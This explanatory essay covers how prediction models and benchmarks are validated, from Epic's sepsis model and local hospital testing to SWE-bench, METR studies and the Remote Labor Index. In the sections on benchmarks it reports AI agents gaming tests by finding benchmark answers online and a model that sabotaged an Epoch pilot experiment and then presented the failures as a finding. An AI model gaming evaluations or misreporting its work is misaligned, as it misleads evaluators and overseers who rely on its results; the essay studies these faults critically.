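The most direct way to check a test label is to compare it with a better measure of the outcome in a random sample of cases. If there are two possible outcomes and the label disagrees with the better measure in 3% of cases, the model's true accuracy is within 3 points of its measured accuracy, apart from sampling error. The better of two models will also stay ahead if its measured lead is more than twice the disagreement rate, here 6 points. If the lead is smaller, the evaluator should rescore both models using the better measure.

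An overall label error rate of 3% can hide a serious problem. If all the errors fall on a group that makes up a tenth of the population, 30% of that group's labels are wrong. The evaluator should therefore compare people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, to see whether they have the same outcome on the better measure. This doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for choosing the least biased of three health labels and found that it worked with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

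The better measure must not share the proxy's flaw. Arrest records from a second police force are a poor check on arrest records from the first, but a survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered includes some that the police never heard about. If no better measure exists, the evaluator can train or test the model with several plausible labels. If the decision stays the same under all of them, the choice of label matters little. In the health study, the decision changed a great deal depending on the label, which was a reason to ask what the programme was for.

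Evaluators can check a benchmark by keeping the concept it tests and changing everything else, such as by rewording the questions, switching from multiple choice to free answers, or replacing an AI grader with a human one. If the models' order changes, the original ranking partly reflected the format. Evaluators can also compare the benchmark's rankings with those of benchmarks for rival concepts. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, passed this second check because its rankings agreed far more with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

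## The case for testing models where they will be used

Even a test with a sound label shows only how a model did on the patients, equipment and years it covered. Many medical statisticians conclude that a hospital shouldn't rely on a score from elsewhere. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to keep testing it afterwards.

Medicine's usual safeguard is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that its builders didn't use. Some journals require it for publishing a new model. Researchers often call a model that does well "validated", but *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* objects to the word because it suggests that the model has met some agreed standard. Readers may even mistake the word for approval to use the model on patients.

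### Why one good result does not carry over

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's performance will always vary because patients and measurements differ and change over time.

Patients differ even between hospitals that treat the same disease. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model in the study ranked patients more accurately at the cancer centres.

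Differences in measurement can be harder to notice. One model for finding hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner and the urgency of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned a lot about how the hospital handled suspected fractures, which is little help in a hospital that handles them differently.

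A model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, gave patients in Great Britain and Ireland an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only this measure would have missed the growing overestimate.

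A model's performance can vary greatly between sites. Researchers tested one model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found an average AUROC of 0.77. From the spread of the results, they calculated that the AUROC at a new site would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87. The number of deaths there could be from about a quarter to nearly twice what the model predicted.

Van Calster and colleagues add that even dozens of good results would not guarantee success at the next hospital. No finding from data can offer that guarantee, so the practical question is how often models fail badly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies with external validation, in which most models did worse on the outside data. Almost a quarter of the studies reported that performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from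 0 to 1. A good external result is useful evidence, but a hospital that relies on it alone takes a considerable risk.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without showing anyone the results, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests for as long as the model is in use. Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers often choose external datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble data from the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on how staff work, such as which tests doctors order, so Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model for predicting readmissions that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

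### What each kind of test can show

Tests of medical AI differ in whether the patients are past or current, and in whether staff see the model's output.

| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective external validation | Researchers run the model on old records from another place or time | How well the model ranks those patients, and whether its probabilities are right | Whether the model gets the same data in time during live use |
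| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the scores | Accuracy with live data, and the number of alerts per day | Whether alerts change care |
| Live observation | Staff see the alerts, and researchers record what happens | How staff respond, and how much work the alerts create | What would have happened without the alerts |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards get the model's help | Whether the help changes care or outcomes | Whether it would do so with other staff and patients |

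Running a model silently, on live data but without showing clinicians its output, can expose faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a test on old records may treat a blood result as available when the nurse took the sample, although the live model would receive it an hour later. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap*, a guide to using AI around surgery, places silent running between tests on old records and use at the bedside, followed by a study of the effect on patients.

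### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. It also supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and Epic told them its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

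In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested that claim on records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

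Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two tests defined sepsis differently, not only because the model had moved to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Michigan used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Singh considered Epic's definition the wrong one for patients and hospitals, though he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

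Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation. But Michigan's threshold of six was within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended, and a different threshold couldn't have raised the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That study looked at the outcome that matters most, but an association alone can't show that the alerts caused the reduction.

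#### Nine hospitals, nine results

One poor result could have been specific to Michigan. A later comparison covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals where fewer than 5% did.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. If so, the model works least well in the hospitals that see the most sepsis. However, nine hospitals are too few to separate these causes. The model's AUROC was only 0.60 even at a hospital where 6.5% of patients had sepsis.

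#### Predictions that followed the doctors

A sepsis alert is most useful before staff suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked whether Epic's model could give such early warnings. They used data from 77,582 stays at Michigan's medical center from 2018 to 2020. For each patient, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, and they varied that cutoff. They counted several orders as signs that staff suspected sepsis: antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen.

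| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the definition and any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis before the patient met the definition of it. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore came from scores it produced after staff had begun to act. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the data the model uses reflect clinicians' suspicions.

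The 0.47 may be somewhat too low, because the model has less data to work with early in a stay. As with the peak scores in the Berlin sepsis study, patients without sepsis, who stayed for a median of 86 hours, also had more time to get a high score by chance than patients whose scores were cut off early. But even if the true figure were somewhat higher, the model would have given doctors little early warning.

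The finding also complicates the case for local testing, because a local test is useful only if it evaluates predictions made while staff could still act on them. All three AUROCs come from the same hospital, patients and model. If Michigan had included every score until discharge, its local test would have produced an AUROC of 0.87 and appeared to confirm Epic's claim.

### The second version at four health systems

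Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems just after each had switched to the updated model. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

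| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before patients met the definition of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first sign of suspicion as well | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
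| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the top result slightly exceeded what Epic had originally promised. The new version also lost little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores from after the first sign of suspicion. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the results at Michigan and Oregon and lower than those at the other two sites.

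But a threshold that suits one site can fail at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Most alerts were also still wrong. Staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

The figures exclude patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%.

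Every site had adjusted the model to its own patients before the study began, so nobody knows how well it would have done without adjustment. The study was also not designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

### Other Epic tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients, and compared Epic's figures with those from outside tests.

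| Epic's model predicts | Studies | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside tests | Range in outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

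Like the sepsis model, some other models fell far short of their reported performance, but not all did. On average, the deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported. The range across sites is more useful to a buyer than the average, because any one hospital's result may differ from the average.

Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups of patients. The readmission model's 0.51 was for 467 people receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital, and the deterioration model's 0.63 was for 500 people with COVID-19. Patients who resemble one another are usually harder to rank, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on a general ward. The evidence on sepsis is also narrower than the number of patients suggests, because nine of the eleven sites belong to one network, and the other two sets of records come from Michigan and overlap in time.

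The same threshold also gave different results in different patient groups. At a threshold of 45, the end-of-life model identified 63% of the patients who died in a group with advanced cancer, but only 23% of those who died in a general group of people aged 65 or older.

### Sepsis Watch and the case for portability

Sepsis Watch, a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina, is the best evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the health system where it was developed. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, despite the different state, the later years and the pandemic.

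An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports results with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct, and the departments would have received one to seven alerts a day. On average, the correct alerts came three and a half to five hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

These results count against any claim that a model needs local retraining to work elsewhere. Models still need local testing, though, because performance varied more across the four sites than the AUROCs suggest. If each site had set its threshold so that 20% of alerts were right, the model would have caught 76% of cases at the largest department but only 27% at the one with the highest AUROC.

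The Sepsis Watch study has other limitations. Some of the model's developers also wrote the study, and it used old records. Its definition of sepsis required an order for a blood culture, so it couldn't count patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. The study also covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department. Epic's second version did best at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, so Sepsis Watch may have been consistent partly because it was tested in an easier setting. Nobody has compared the two models on the same patients.

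### When a randomised trial agrees with the records

Accuracy on current patients still doesn't show that a model helps them. Mammography screening is one of the clearest cases of a trial supporting what old records had suggested. Studies of stored mammograms had indicated that AI could take over part of the reading without missing more cancers. Sweden's MASAI trial tested this by randomly assigning about 80,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk, and most mammograms then went to one radiologist instead of two.

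Kristina Lång and colleagues published the first results in 2023. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The results didn't show whether AI reduced deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The results also depend on the setting, because the software couldn't save a second reading in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

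A trial's results can also differ from what historical records suggest. In the Wisconsin bail trial, showing a judge a risk tool's recommendations didn't reduce the judge's errors. But a model with a mediocre score can help if it prompts staff to do something useful sooner. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found signs of this in a trial of sepsis alerts in an emergency department, published in 2022. Patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. A hospital that looked only at a model's AUROC could therefore reject a tool that would have helped its patients, or buy one that changes nothing.

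### Cost and small samples

Testing a model locally takes staff who can extract the records, define the outcome and interpret the results, and critics can point out that most hospitals have no data scientists. Hospitals commonly install sepsis models without doing any of this work. Testing takes less work once a model is running, because its scores are already in the records. In the Michigan study of early warnings, the researchers only had to retrieve the scores and analyse them, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

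Small hospitals take a long time to collect even the usual minimum of 100 to 200 cases, and more staff wouldn't solve this. In the 2021 study, Michigan had 200 sepsis cases in less than a month. At the 3.3% rate that Wong and colleagues found, a hospital with 3,000 patients a year would need one to two years, and by then its patients or the model might have changed. Adjusting the model would take even longer, because Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for this, nearly 12 years' worth at such a hospital.

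A small hospital can get more from its data by combining them with results from elsewhere. Suppose that after six months it has seen 50 sepsis cases, and the model caught 22 of them, or 44%. The standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 58%. Suppose also that at many other hospitals using the same threshold, the model catches 60% on average, and that the true figures vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 8 points. If this hospital is otherwise typical of the group, the best estimate weighs the two sources by their precision:

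$$\hat{s}=\frac{\tau^2\,s_{\text{local}}+v\,\bar{s}}{\tau^2+v}=\frac{64\times 44\%+49\times 60\%}{64+49}\approx 51\%$$

Here $s_{\text{local}}$ is the local result, $\bar{s}$ is the average elsewhere, $\tau$ is the standard deviation between hospitals (8 points) and $v$ is the square of the local standard error (7 points). The new interval, about 41% to 61%, is narrower. If the model's performance hardly varied between hospitals, $\tau$ would be small and the estimate would depend mostly on the outside results, but if it varied a lot, the hospital would have to rely mainly on its own 50 cases.

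External validation at many sites shows how much a model's performance varies, and so how much local evidence the next hospital needs. This is a better use of external validation than treating it as a pass-or-fail test. Youssef and colleagues go too far in wanting to replace it altogether, at least for hospitals that see few cases.

### Harm during testing

Silent running raises an ethical problem if the model works, because staff don't see warnings that could have helped their patients. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care. Going live without a test is also risky, because false alarms can lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore the correct ones.

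A silent period, in which the model runs but staff don't see its alerts, is usually justified before a hospital adopts a model. Patients receive the care they would have had anyway, and at a large hospital the period can be short. The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the model flags someone in obvious danger whom nobody is treating. Once staff rely on a live model, switching off its alerts for a test is much harder to justify, so a hospital that skips the silent period may not get another chance to see how its patients fare without the model.

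### Outcomes that the alerts have changed

Repeated testing is also harder to interpret once staff respond to a model, because their response can change who counts as a case. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ failure occurred around the time that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would have met this definition without any alert. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more patients whose organs are failing for another reason, those ten also count as sepsis cases, and the share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 30%. If early treatment instead prevents organ failure in five of the original 20, the share falls to 15%, even though the alerts helped those five patients.

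Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated their results, but they point out that sepsis was about as common as before the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version. Neither fact rules out the problem, because extra cases and prevented cases could cancel out, and the earlier rates may themselves reflect years of alerts. Duke's developers expect a similar problem when they update Sepsis Watch. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, they note that its alerts may prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, which any retraining will have to take into account.

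Youssef and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that recurring local tests can robustly assess a model's usefulness. The first test, during a silent period, is the easiest to interpret, and later ones become harder to interpret the more closely staff follow the model. Doctors who haven't seen the alerts could review a sample of cases and judge which patients had sepsis, but this would correct only for the extra cases, not the prevented ones. To measure the prevented cases, a hospital would have to keep hiding the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients, which becomes harder to defend the better the model seems to work.

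## Whether benchmark scores predict useful work by general-purpose AI

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients because the model does one job. People use general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT for thousands of jobs, such as writing software, checking contracts and answering questions about symptoms, so no buyer can test them all. Most buyers rely on published benchmark scores instead. How well a score predicts useful work depends on how researchers turned old material into test tasks, and on what people do with the model's answers.

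### How benchmarks reuse finished work

Researchers build many benchmarks for language models from work that people have already finished, because finished work comes with an answer to grade against.

| Past material | The model's task | How researchers grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Answer the question | Compare the answer with the official one |
| Closed software issues | Change the code to fix the problem | Run the project's automatic tests |
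| Finished freelance projects | Produce the files the client wanted | People compare them with the freelancer's files |

Exam questions and software fixes are often on the public web, and developers train models on text from the web. A model may therefore have seen a test's questions or answers during training, a fault called contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the tasks and can solve a share $a$ of the others. Its score is then

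$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the tasks and can solve half of the rest scores 65%. It would outscore a model that has memorised nothing and can solve 60% of the tasks, although the second model would do better on new work.

An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can also find answers while it takes the test, and a pass-or-fail score counts this as success. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from logs, which record each step an agent takes. Some web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's dataset online, and some cybersecurity agents found the solutions to hacking exercises in blog posts.

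Finished work is also better defined than work in progress, because somebody has already established what the problem was, whether it was worth solving and what counted as a solution. If researchers want a program to do the grading, they have to leave out jobs whose results it can't check, such as deciding which feature to build next.

Some researchers avoid old material by paying professionals to write new tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one such benchmark, APEX-Agents, in *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the benchmark's tasks, and its builders used language models to make them harder. Epoch AI finds it unclear how much this made the tasks differ from actual work.

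### How SWE-bench turns closed issues into tests

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has been the best-known test of AI programming. They built it from the public history of 12 popular open-source projects written in the Python language:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.
2. They kept those that the project's maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests.
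3. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only changes that made at least one failing test pass.

This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It solves the task if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

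The filters exclude issues that maintainers discussed and then closed without changing anything, as well as fixes that nobody wrote a test for. Like a bank's repayment records, the benchmark covers only cases that got through an earlier decision. It is also narrow, since 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a later selection, come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### What audits of the tests found

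A project's tests can be too weak and accept a bad fix, or too narrow and reject a good one. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan and colleagues, 2024) audited the fixes counted as successes for one GPT-4 agent. For about a third of them, the issue text or its comments already contained the solution. Nearly another third were wrong or incomplete but still passed the tests. Without these cases, the agent's success rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%.

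In 2024, OpenAI looked for the opposite fault, tests that reject valid solutions. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, and they judged that 61% had tests that might do this. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that isn't in the issue. They also found that 38% of the issues were too vague. OpenAI released 500 tasks without serious faults as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of these, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

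Even the cleaned version had many flawed tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests or descriptions. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the leading models were then scoring about 81%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some of the tasks. Near that limit, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark.

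### SWE-bench in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. SWE-bench Pro's 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects. Some projects are private code from start-ups, and the public ones have licences that discourage companies from training on them.

| Version | Tasks | Early leading score | Later leading score |
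|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 2% | Largely replaced by Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | 33% | About 81% by early 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | 23% | About 80% by mid-2026 |

The last figure, for Claude Fable 5, comes from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. If it is right, the harder benchmark lost most of its room for improvement in less than a year. People have already started using newer benchmarks. In *Bad benchmarks and evals*, Luu complains of constantly seeing people cite two of them, DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench, as proof that their favourite model is best.

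Improving a benchmark can also make it less like real work. To make the tests in SWE-bench Pro fair, people added the missing requirements to each issue, including the names of any functions the tests call. But a programmer at work usually has to find out such requirements by asking colleagues or reading the code.

### Faults that raise and lower agents' scores

Other agent benchmarks have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. Doing nothing can pass when the right response is to refuse a customer's request, because the grader checks only that the booking hasn't changed.

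Kirgis and colleagues found that flaws in benchmarks can also make agents score too low. On a set of airline tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench, they measured how often leading agents succeeded on the same task in all five of five attempts. Mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this figure by nearly 50%. They also report that a scoring fault in another benchmark understated one Claude model's result by 16%, and that missing or broken tools made capable agents fail.

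A fault in a benchmark therefore doesn't show that models are worse than their scores suggest. But two agents with the same score can differ greatly in the damage they do when they fail. In the logs, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which would matter more in real use than a lost point.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, checked whether people who run software projects would accept code that passes the tests. In a small study from August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair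 an attempt that had passed.

A larger study followed in March 2026, in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Kirgis and colleagues list this result among the threats to using benchmark scores as a guide to real work.

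Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's passing fixes, METR would count this as 50%.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. It rose over time, but by about 10 points a year less than the score did, so the gap was widening among these models. METR points out an important limit of the study, which is that the agents had one attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. The result shows that passing the tests is a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, but it does not show how many of the rejected fixes the agents could have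 repaired. The study also predates the models of late 2026.

### Whether AI tools make developers faster

Code that needs repair can still save time, but in a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The 16 developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

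This result was surprising for tools built on models with good benchmark scores, but the setting was unusual. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The projects were also large and had high standards that nobody had fully written down.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

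METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 tasks and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer holds back 40 of the tasks where AI helps, the average saving on the remaining 60 is only about 8%. Randomisation can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks.

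Together, the two studies suggest that the tools improved between early and late 2025, but they don't give a usable figure for how much. METR decided to redesign the experiment. As people come to depend on AI, it becomes harder to arrange a fair comparison with work done without it. A similar problem arises in hospitals whose staff rely on sepsis alerts.

### Members of the public who ask chatbots for medical advice

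The developers were experts who could recognise a bad answer. In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean (who also led the review of 445 benchmarks) and colleagues studied people who mostly couldn't. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever the participant would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

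| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the model's correct suggestion from among several wrong ones. The models had the medical knowledge that exam questions measure, but users got little benefit from it in conversation. The models were from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. Finding out whether people do better with them would take another trial, because neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests with simulated patients predicted how real people fared.

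Caban describes a similar weakness in tests of customer service agents, which often use a second language model to play the customer. In a study with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Speakers of African American English had worse results than speakers of standard American English, which an average score wouldn't show.

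### Measuring the person's ability instead

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, gather 28 cases in which they think good test results went with poor results in use. They argue that evaluators should measure how a person's abilities change, and define a system's utility as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ is a list of measures of what the person can do, such as making good decisions or remembering what they learned. The answer depends on the comparison. Suppose a junior programmer can fix six of ten bugs alone and eight with an assistant. After a year of relying on it, the programmer can fix only five alone. The assistant helped the programmer fix two more bugs at first, but the programmer can now fix one fewer without it.

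Few benchmarks cover such long-term effects, which is a real gap. The 28 cases are weaker evidence that scores usually mislead, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases where scores had misled. The cases also include the first Epic sepsis model and the COMPAS risk tool, which aren't general-purpose models. Researchers also have to study cases where scores held up to find out how often they predict performance in real use.

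### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

The best evidence that better models do more useful work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025. Its 240 projects, most of them from online freelance platforms, cover fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. For each project, an AI agent receives the client's original brief and files. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that people then compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

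At the launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. Scale AI reports that these would have earned it $1,720. The whole set was worth about $144,000, so Manus completed only 1.2% of the work by value. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including cut-off videos and empty folders.

Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 35% to 48%, far above the earlier figure. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates of about 21%.

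Scores on the index rose over the same period as scores on ordinary benchmarks, which is evidence that models were getting better at more than taking tests. The grading isn't automated, so a model can't succeed by satisfying a few automatic checks. But the index is a benchmark of finished projects with complete briefs, and it excludes work that requires talking to the client or joining a team. A rate of 41.3% also doesn't mean that a client could hand over 41.3% of such projects, unless the client can tell which ones the agent has done well, and checking all of them takes time.

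### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In the first round of a test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. People graded the results against lists of requirements that employees have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

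The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

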